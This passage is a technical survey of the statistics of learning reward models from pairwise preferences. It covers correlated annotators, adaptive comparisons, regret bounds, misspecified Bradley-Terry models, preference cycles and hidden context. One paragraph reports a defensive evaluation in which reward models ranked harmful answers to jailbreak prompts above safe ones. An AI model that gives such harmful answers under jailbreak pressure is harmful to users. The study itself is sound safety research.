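AI judges can be more alike than people. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families and found that their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. An average correlation of 0.44 between the judges' errors would produce this result. When a single model labels a whole dataset, there is only one annotator, and resampling the comparisons cannot show how another judge's labels would have differed.

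For the uniform bound, we can reuse the argument from U-statistics. Taking one comparison from each annotator gives an independent sample of 100, and the full average is an average of such samples. The bound on the expected excess log loss is then 8/√100 = 0.8, which is more than the log loss of a coin toss. This is too pessimistic when ρ is small, because the argument allows for annotators who repeat themselves completely. Substituting 1,680 for n would give 0.20, but this is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes the variance of one average and the uniform bound concerns the worst of many functions. The guaranteed 95% margin of a held-out test also rises, from 0.054 to 0.54, when its 10,000 comparisons come from 100 annotators.

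Standard errors are easier to correct, by summing the gradients within each annotator before applying the sandwich formula. With 100 annotators, however, the estimated covariance matrix of the gradients has rank at most 100, so for a reward with 4,096 features it gives zero variance in most directions. The loss of precision also varies between weights. If annotators differ mainly in their taste for length, the weight on length loses most of its precision and the other weights lose little.

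Another approach is to model the differences between annotators. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common version that multiplies the reward difference by a reliability parameter for each annotator. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates the reward and the parameters for annotator differences together. It proves that the joint estimate is asymptotically normal and derives confidence intervals for the reward that include the uncertainty about those differences. The intervals use the inverse Fisher information, so they assume the model captures everything that one person's judgements have in common. A reliability parameter can represent how consistent a person is, but not a taste for long answers.

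### Pairs chosen in the light of earlier answers

Developers save labelling effort by asking about the pairs that currently seem most informative. This causes no difficulty if the rule for choosing pairs doesn't use the answers. For example, Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the pair whose feature difference the data cover worst. That rule depends only on features, so the developer could list all the pairs before seeing any answer. A rule based on Fisher information, however, depends on the estimated reward and therefore on earlier answers.

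Using earlier results to decide whether to collect more comparisons can bias even a simple average. Suppose a developer compares two equally good responses ten times, stops if the first has won fewer than five, and otherwise makes 90 more comparisons. The first response's win share then averages 44%, not 50%, because the developer collects more data after a lucky start, which pulls the share back toward 50%, but not after an unlucky one.

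The likelihood-ratio proof for independent data still works. For any pair, the ratio of a candidate's probability for the observed choice to the true probability has expected value 1. Given everything that happened before round t, the pair in round t is fixed and only the judge's choice is random, so the expected ratio is still 1. The product of the ratios then has expected value 1 after every round. By Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's for such products, the probability that the product ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. With N candidates, the probability that any of them ever exceeds the true model's total log-likelihood by more than ln(N/δ) is at most δ. For a million candidates and δ = 0.05, this threshold is 16.8. The guarantee covers all rounds together, so it holds whenever the developer stops.

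The square-root version of the argument goes through in the same way and gives, for the maximum likelihood estimate,

h₁² + h₂² + … + h_T² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ),

where h_t² is the squared Hellinger distance between the fitted and true choice probabilities on the pair asked in round t. With independent draws, we could turn this into a statement about fresh pairs from the same source. When answers steer the choice there is no such source, and the inequality covers only the pairs actually asked. A response that the developer dropped after two unlucky losses may be the best of all, and the bound allows any error in its reward.

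When comparisons are chosen adaptively, confidence intervals are harder to make valid than confidence sets, because the normal approximation relies on averages that adaptive choice distorts. According to the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, valid inference is still largely an open problem when developers collect comparisons adaptively from annotators who differ.

### Regret when the learner picks the pairs

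A learner can do well by being accurate only on the pairs it asks about, if it keeps asking about the responses it might use. Theorists measure its success by cumulative regret, which is the sum over T rounds of the difference between the best available reward and the average reward of the two options compared. If this sum grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round goes to zero.

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, proved an error bound for adaptively chosen comparisons with linear rewards on trajectories. They use a confidence set for the weights that holds at all rounds, with errors measured by the matrix of feature differences from the compared pairs. With fixed pairs, the noise in the gradient contributes a term of order d, the number of features. When the pairs are chosen adaptively, the matrix depends on the noise, and d becomes 2d ln(1 + T/d) after T comparisons,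 for the smallest regularisation their theorem allows. That is about 14d for ten features and 10,000 comparisons.

Their algorithm discards every policy that some other policy clearly beats, then compares the two remaining policies whose difference is most uncertain. Each comparison reduces the uncertainty in its own direction, so the squared uncertainties over all rounds add up to about d log T. This bound and the radius of the confidence set together give a cumulative regret of order κd√T, up to logarithmic factors. For R = 4 and ten features, with constants and logarithms set to 1, the average regret falls below 1 after about 325,000 comparisons.

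A method that chooses its own comparisons can keep choosing uninformative ones. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyse VPO, which favours responses whose reward might be high and draws both sides of each comparison from the current policy. In their example, one response has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. If the first comparison leaves out the good response, the policy favours the two bad ones, because their rewards relative to the good one are still uncertain. It then compares them with each other, which does nothing to reduce that uncertainty. With probability at least 16%, the policy's penalised objective stays at least 0.5 below the optimum for exp(R/β)/2 rounds, where β is the weight of the Kullback-Leibler penalty. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is about 240 million rounds.

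Drawing one response in each comparison from a fixed reference model instead can also fail, because a poor reference loses nearly every comparison. Li and Yan compare the current policy with the previous one, which is similar to the opponent updates in the method for avoiding exp(R). Their cumulative regret is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with factors that grow polynomially in the other parameters. At β = 0.02 the exponent is 0.505, close to the usual 1/2. But the theorem covers a single prompt with a finite list of A responses and no shared features, and the bound contains A², so the result is not very informative when the responses are the enormous number of possible texts.

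For general reward classes, the number of candidates does not by itself determine the regret. For example, there might be a million candidate reward functions, each giving a reward of 4 to a different response and 0 to the rest. The logarithm of their number is only about 14, and after a modest sample the fitted model predicts most random pairs well, since nearly all of them are ties. But finding the good response may take hundreds of thousands of comparisons, because a pair that doesn't include it gives almost no information about which response it is.

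The eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013, captures this difficulty. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, define a version for comparisons. The uncertainty of a new pair is the largest possible value of

|disagreement on the new pair| / √(ξ + sum of squared disagreements on earlier pairs),

over any two candidates in the class, where ξ is a small positive constant. Cap the squared uncertainty at 1 in each round and add up the rounds. The dimension is the largest total that any sequence of pairs can produce. It is of order d log T for linear rewards. In the example with one good response, it is close to T, the largest possible value, until T reaches about the number of responses, and it grows much more slowly after that.

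Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, use a modified dimension to move κ from the main term of the regret to a lower-order term. Their algorithm chooses the pair of responses with the largest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference. As learning proceeds, both responses come close to the best one, so the comparisons become near-ties, where σ is steepest. The main term therefore contains the slope of σ at a tie.

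Their confidence set, of the same kind as Zhan and colleagues', is much larger than necessary for a finite class. With a million candidates, R = 4, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 comparisons, their formula allows a total log loss about 5,800 above the minimum, whereas the likelihood-ratio argument gives a threshold of 16.8. Calling every pair a tie gives a total log loss of 6,931, so the set would still include that rule if the best candidate's average loss were 0.44.

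Wu and colleagues avoid the √T by measuring regret in the penalised objective, where the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence or one of several alternatives. Because the shortfall in this objective is quadratic in the reward error, the regret is at most of the order of a sum of squared uncertainties, which the eluder dimension bounds directly. They describe the resulting bound as growing like log T, but it multiplies ln(NT/δ) by the eluder dimension, which can itself grow like log T even for a class of two functions. The bound can therefore grow like (log T)².

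| Result | Reward class | Cumulative regret, without logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Linear, d features | κd√T |
| Li and Yan | A separate reward for each response | T^((β+1)/(β+2)) × polynomial factors |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | General | √(dimension × ln N × T) + κ × lower-order term |
| Wu and colleagues | Finite, containing the true reward | dimension × ln N / β |

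For an infinite class, N is a covering number. Wu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, for which κ is only about 5, so their bound does not show how the regret would grow with R. Their method must compute the uncertainty of response pairs in every round, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. They therefore propose a second method that avoids this calculation and comes within order 1/T of the best penalised objective.

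## When no reward in the class fits the preferences

Most of the bounds so far assume that some reward in the class gives the true choice probabilities. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked what happens to a maximum likelihood estimate when no model in the class is true. Under general conditions, it still converges, and its limit is the model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution. (Its standard errors then require the sandwich variance.)

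The reason is short. If the data come from a distribution p, the expected log-likelihood of a model q is

E log q = E log p − KL(p, q),

and the first term on the right is the same for every q. Maximising the likelihood on a large sample therefore comes close to minimising the divergence. The uniform bounds still hold relative to the member of the class with the lowest population risk, written r° from here on.

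For comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues' decomposition of the log loss gives the same result for winning probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. So the limit r° depends on the choice of pairs as well as on the preferences. If the model is correct and the pairs link all the items, the choice of pairs affects only the precision.

For a fixed list of items, setting the slope in each score to zero gives

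Σⱼ wᵢⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ for every item i,

where wᵢⱼ is the share of comparisons between i and j, and pᵢⱼ is the true probability that i wins. This is Zermelo's equation with expected wins in place of observed ones. Even a wrong model therefore predicts each item's total number of wins correctly, but it can be wrong about which opponents those wins come from.

### When a Bradley-Terry model fits

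Pukdee and colleagues also give an exact condition for a Bradley-Terry model to fit. The odds for a pair are the probability of the record "y beats y′" divided by that of "y′ beats y". The model fits if and only if there is a positive function h, which may depend on the context, such that the odds equal h(y)/h(y′) for every pair that occurs in the data. The reward is then ln h. When the model fits, the odds around any closed loop of comparisons multiply to 1, because every h cancels.

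The condition always holds if the winner and the loser are drawn independently, given the context, from two distributions p₊ and p₋. The reward is then ln(p₊/p₋). Conversely, independent draws can reproduce any Bradley-Terry preferences. A developer can enforce independence by taking winners from a good generator and losers from a bad one. Editing a bad response to produce the good one makes the two dependent, which Pukdee and colleagues treat as a warning sign. Dependence doesn't prove that the condition fails, though, because a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model still does so when the two responses are similar.

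The condition is difficult to check on real data. Tests of conditional independence work poorly with thousands of features. The loop test requires loops, and a dataset has none if each response appears in only one comparison. To create loops, a developer would have to ask judges to compare all three pairs from the same three responses.

### Three items in a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 70%. The odds around the loop multiply to (7/3)³ = 12.7, but any rewards would make them multiply to 1, so no rewards fit. If judges compare the three pairs equally often, each item wins half of its comparisons. Equal rewards predict the same win rate, so the fitted rewards converge to equality, and the model gives each item a 50% chance of winning every comparison. Its log loss is 0.693, compared with 0.611 for the true probabilities. Collecting more comparisons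 can't remove this difference of 0.082, which is about as large as the uniform bound on the statistical error of a linear reward with R = 4 and 10,000 comparisons.

The fitted rewards depend on how often each pair is compared. If nobody compares C with A, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly, with A 0.85 above B and B 0.85 above C. It then predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, but the true figure is 30%. Testing the model on held-out comparisons of the same two pairs would not reveal the error. Even if 10% of the comparisons are between C and A, with the rest split equally between the other two pairs, the model predicts that A beats C 71% of the time. The developer could make B or C rank highest by neglecting a different pair.

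Cycles can arise even when every judge is consistent. If a third of judges rank the items A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Consistent judges cannot push all three probabilities above 2/3, because a single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences. If all three probabilities are 70%, some judges must be changing their standards from pair to pair.

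Pukdee and colleagues tested their theory by adding up to 20 three-item cycles per context to Bradley-Terry preferences over 16 items, with rewards between −1 and 1. Each cycle gives every item in it as many extra wins as extra losses, so r° does not change. They trained the same small neural network on the data with and without cycles, using five random seeds.

| Comparisons | Reward error, no cycles | Reward error, cycles | Probability error, no cycles | Probability error, cycles |
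|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The reward error is the root mean square distance from r°, and it shrinks about equally in both cases. The mean absolute error in choice probabilities is larger with cycles at every sample size, since no reward can represent them. It is 1.5 times as large at 128 comparisons and 2.4 times as large at 131,072, because more data reduces only the statistical part of the error. The experiment provides less evidence about rates. With 1,024 times as much data, an error proportional to 1/√n would fall by a factor of 32, but these reward errors fell by factors of only 2.5 and 3.5. The design also deliberately keeps the target r° fixed, whereas most departures from the Bradley-Terry model would move it.

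### Judges who want different things

A model can fit the choice probabilities perfectly and still mislead. Suppose that for 70% of people A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and for the other 30% it is 3 lower. The mean difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so B is better on average. If each person follows a Bradley-Terry model, A wins with probability

0.7σ(1) + 0.3σ(−3) = 0.526,

and with unlimited data the fitted difference is ln(0.526/0.474) = +0.10.

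The fitted difference has the wrong sign because σ flattens out. Each minority member's preference is three times as strong as a majority member's, but it moves the winning probability only about twice as far from one half (0.45 compared with 0.23). If all the differences were a tenth as large, σ would be nearly straight over their range, and the fitted difference would be −0.019, close to the mean of −0.02.

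More data makes matters worse here, because after about 1,400 comparisons a 95% confidence interval typically lies entirely on the wrong side of zero. A test of fit cannot detect the problem if each person answers only once, because a population in which everyone has a difference of +0.10 would produce exactly the same data.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge was. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which helps the majority slightly but harms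 the minority a great deal.

When all pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted rewards rank the items by Borda count, which is an item's average probability of beating the others. Ranking by Borda count is an old voting rule. The result holds because each item's predicted total wins equal its actual total wins, and when all pairs have equal weight, an item with a higher reward has more predicted wins.

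A Borda count can rank one item above another that a majority prefers. Suppose 55% of people rank three items A, B, C, another 40% rank them B, C, A, and 5% rank them C, B, A. A beats each of the others 55% of the time, but B beats C 95% of the time, so B has the most wins in total. The Bradley-Terry fit gives B a reward 0.44 higher than A's and predicts that B beats A 61% of the time, but B actually does so 45% of the time. If the people who prefer A also care more, A has the highest mean reward as well. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward can disagree with the mean reward even when the majority agrees with the mean on every pair.

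The fitted reward ranks items in the order of their mean rewards if hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every item's reward. An annotator's random lapses might meet this condition, but a taste for long answers doesn't, because it favours some responses over others. Without such an assumption, no deterministic method can always recover the order of the mean rewards from comparisons alone.

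Their remedy is to fit a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some comparisons concern helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Ranking answers by the 1st percentile of their score distribution reduced this to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The improvement came from this cautious ranking, since without it the same model scored the harmful answer higher for 32% of the prompts.

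The fitted distributions also showed that the data were missing information. In one version, the responses explained 89% of the variance in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness alone, 77% on harmlessness alone, and 53% on the two combined. But a distribution fitted to comparisons still depends on assumptions about its shape. With normal distributions, the model gives an item a better than even chance of winning exactly when its mean score is higher, so in the two-item example it would also rank A first.

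### The loss in average utility

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much such errors can lower users' average utility. The paper assumes that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers one response to another with probability σ(R × the difference in utility). A method's distortion is the largest ratio, over all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves with unlimited data.

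If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about

(R/4) / (σ(R) − 1/2)

when there are many possible responses. This is 2.07 for R = 4, and roughly R/2 for large R. The numerator is how far the winning probability would move from one half if σ kept its initial slope up to R, and the denominator is how far it actually moves. In the proof, a small group cares a great deal about one response and everyone else cares slightly about all the others, with group sizes chosen so that every pair is tied. The data then contain no clue about which response is special.

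The loss can occur even without tiny groups or tiny utilities. For R = 4, suppose 40% of users get a utility of 1 from A and 0 from B, while the other 60% get 0.4 from B and 0 from A. A wins 49.4% of comparisons, although its average utility is 0.40, compared with 0.24 for B.

When the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently, the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count. This ranking has a distortion of at most the square of the expression above, which is 4.3 for R = 4. That bound applies if the developer can choose any response. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can grow exponentially with R if the language model has to stay close to a reference model.

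Their construction depends on which pairs judges compare. In a version with R = 4, 93% of users have utilities of 0.25, 0 and 1 for A, B and C, and the other 7% have utilities of 0, 1 and 0. B beats C 8.5% of the time, and A beats C 7.9% of the time. If the developer draws C more than about 57 times as often as A or B, comparisons with C dominate the fit and B gets a higher reward than A, even though A beats B 68% of the time and has more than three times its average utility. This wouldn't matter if the language model could produce C, but if the reference model almost never produces C, the language model has to choose between A and B, and it chooses B.

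If the two sides of a comparison are not independent draws, the distortion can have no upper limit, whatever R is. Gölz and colleagues consider this a warning about Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that fits one Bradley-Terry score per model and deliberately samples new and highly ranked models more often. They prove only that bad cases exist and do not estimate how far off the actual ranking is.

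### Fast rates under a wrong model

How fast r̂ approaches r° is a separate question from how good r° is. Localisation gave fast rates because of a link between the variance of the loss differences and the excess risk. The proof of that link relied on exp(−g) having expected value 1, where g is a candidate's loss minus the loss of the best model. The expected value may not equal 1 when the best model is not the true one.

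van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, show that a weaker requirement is enough for bounded losses. Their central condition requires that, for some positive η, the expected value of exp(−ηg) is at most 1 for every candidate. The excess risk then shrinks like 1/n for classes that are not too large, although the bound gets worse as η gets smaller. They also recall a 1999 result by Jonathan Li that for the log loss a convex class has the fast rate whatever the true distribution is. A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.

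Averages of Bradley-Terry choice probabilities generally don't follow a Bradley-Terry model, but averages of linear rewards with bounded weights are again linear rewards with bounded weights. This is enough. In a convex class, the population risk cannot fall as we start to move from r° towards another member r. Its curvature is at least 1/κ, so

L(r) − L(r°) ≥ (mean squared gap between the reward differences of r and r°)/(2κ).

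Because the log loss never has a slope above 1, the expected value of g² is at most 2κ times the excess risk. For R = 4 that factor is 113, compared with 5.3 for a correct model, so this argument still gives the fast rate, but with a much larger constant.

For non-convex classes, van Erven and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Shahar Mendelson that empirical risk minimisation has no fast bound that holds for all true distributions. For example, suppose there are two items and the class contains only two candidates, "A is better by 1" and "B is better by 1", and A wins 50.5% of the time. The two losses differ by exactly 1 on every comparison, and the first candidate's risk is lower by 0.01. After 10,000 comparisons, A's lead in wins has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 100, so the fitted candidate is the wrong one about 16% of the time. The expected excess risk is 0.0016. If the class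 also contained every difference between −1 and 1, the expected excess risk would be about 0.00005.

With a million comparisons, the same 16% chance of error occurs if A wins 50.05% of the time, and the expected excess risk is 0.00016. That is a tenfold reduction for 100 times the data, which is the slow rate. For any fixed winning probability other than one half, the error eventually becomes exponentially rare, but at every sample size some contest is close enough to keep the chance of error at 16%. The central condition holds only for η up to 0.02 when A wins 50.5% of the time, and this limit goes to zero as the contest gets closer.

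Neural networks of a fixed shape generally form a non-convex class, since the average of two networks usually needs a larger network. This does not always lead to the slow rate. Van Erven and colleagues show that selecting a single model has no inherent disadvantage if the best model in the class is also the best among all weighted averages. When this condition fails, averaging the predictions of several models can sometimes restore the 1/n rate.

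These results assume bounded losses, but the loss is unbounded when an item is undefeated, unless the developer limits the rewards. Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, replace boundedness with separate conditions on the two tails of g. For the log loss, their rates apply to a form of Bayesian inference that raises the likelihood to a suitably chosen power η.

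### Bounds with a separate mismatch term

Some recent bounds include the distance between r° and the truth as a separate term. *Mind the Gap* (2026) measures it as the lowest risk in the class minus the average of the lowest risks attainable on each pair separately. In the 70% cycle, a reward could fit any one pair exactly but not all three, so this gap is again 0.082. The paper's guarantees include the gap as an added term and hold without the Bradley-Terry assumption.

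Pukdee and colleagues bound the reward error when preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model but the class does not contain r∗. Their bound includes a statistical term, the squared error of r° on the test pairs, and 16κ²ε² divided by the connectivity, where ε is the root mean square error of r° in choice probabilities. With R = 4, ε = 0.05 and a connectivity of 1, the last term is 128, although a squared error can be at most 64. This term allows for the population risk sloping downwards at r°, which cannot happen in a convex class, so it is unnecessary there.

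Mismatch can also come from the features. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a system that observes a user's words but has to infer the user's goals and beliefs with a fitted model. Errors in that model distort the features from which the system learns the reward. Their bound has a sampling term that vanishes as comparisons accumulate. It also has a mismatch term that depends on the accuracy of the fitted model and a bias from regularisation, neither of which shrinks with more comparisons.

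Hidden states are assumed to mix quickly, so that errors in the inferred state don't build up over a conversation. For example, if the distributions of observations from any two hidden states overlap by at least half, their distributions over the next state must overlap by more than 60%. A user with a fixed goal would violate this assumption, because two different goals would never lead to the same next state.

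Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, treat disagreement among judges as error relative to one ideal judge. Each of M sources labels one comparison in each of K rounds, and ω limits the total deviation of any source's choice probabilities from the ideal ones. Up to logarithmic and other factors, their algorithm has a cumulative regret of

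√(K/M) + ω,

and they prove that no method can do better than the larger of the two terms. With 10,000 rounds and four sources, the first term is 50. Adding sources reduces it but leaves ω unchanged.

Ignoring the deviations can cause large regret. In one of the paper's examples, a method that pools all labels as if they were unbiased has regret of order ω√K. For ω = 50 and K = 10,000, this is 5,000, half the largest possible order, K. However, the guarantee is most useful when deviations are rare or fade over time. If a source is off by five percentage points in every round, ω is 500 after 10,000 rounds and keeps growing in proportion to K, so the average regret never goes to zero.

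### Keeping the reward or modelling preferences directly

One argument for keeping the reward is that r° is a reasonable summary of the preferences even when it is wrong. It predicts the right number of wins for every item, and when all pairs are compared equally often, it ranks items by how often they beat a random rival. This ranking may be all a developer wants when choosing the best of several responses. The developer can also make r° better suited to its intended use by collecting comparisons of the kinds of responses that the language model will choose between. In the example with A, B and C, comparing all three pairs equally often would make r° rank A above B.

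The alternative is to estimate the probability that y beats y′ without assuming that it comes from two scores. Such a model can represent cycles, but it doesn't determine which response is best, so the developer needs another rule for choosing responses. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and co-authors proposed, the language model plays a game against an opponent subject to the same limit on distance from the reference model. The solution is a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against any permitted opponent. Without that limit, this policy produces A, B and C a third of the time each in the 70% cycle.

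Gölz and colleagues prove that this policy attains the smallest possible distortion, 2.07 for R = 4, for any reference model and any choice of pairs that covers all of them. The proof compares it with the permitted policy that has the highest average utility. Write U for the average utility of the Nash policy and U∗ for that of the best one. Straight lines above and below σ show that the Nash policy's winning probability against the best one exceeds one half by at most

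(R/4)U − (σ(R) − 1/2)U∗.

Since the Nash policy wins at least half the time, this expression cannot be negative, and rearranging it gives the bound on U∗/U.

This is an advantage over the reward when the developer cannot control the pairs, but Nash learning still does not recover the mean. In the example with differences of +1 and −3, A wins 52.6% of the time, so Nash learning without a limit on distance also chooses A.

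A reward takes fewer comparisons to estimate than a general preference model. With 1,000 equally strong items and evenly spread pairs, about 200,000 comparisons estimate each Bradley-Terry score with a standard error of 0.1, which gives every winning probability a standard error of about 0.035. Estimating the 499,500 probabilities separately takes 50 million comparisons, even for a larger standard error of 0.05. Using features reduces the number of comparisons needed in both cases, but the general model still has more parameters to estimate. A linear reward on 4,096 features has 4,096 weights, while a general model with log-odds φ(y)·Mφ(y′) has 8.4 million. The matrix M is antisymmetric, so swapping the responses reverses the sign of the log-odds.

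Intermediate models need much less data. Adding one cyclic component, M = uvᵀ − vuᵀ, to the linear reward takes only two more vectors of 4,096 weights each. If preferences are strongly transitive but don't follow the Bradley-Terry curve, the earlier results on random pairs suggest that dropping the curve increases the error by only logarithmic factors.

For mixed populations, changing the data may help more than changing the model. The impossibility result for all methods assumes one comparison per user. With several comparisons per user, a method can use the correlations between one person's answers. With enough repeated, independent judgements from each person, it could estimate everyone's reward differences and average them, which would give −0.2 in the two-item example. This would take many judgements, because a person with a reward difference of −3 chooses A only about once in 21 comparisons.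 The judgements also may not be independent, since people who remember their first answer may repeat it.
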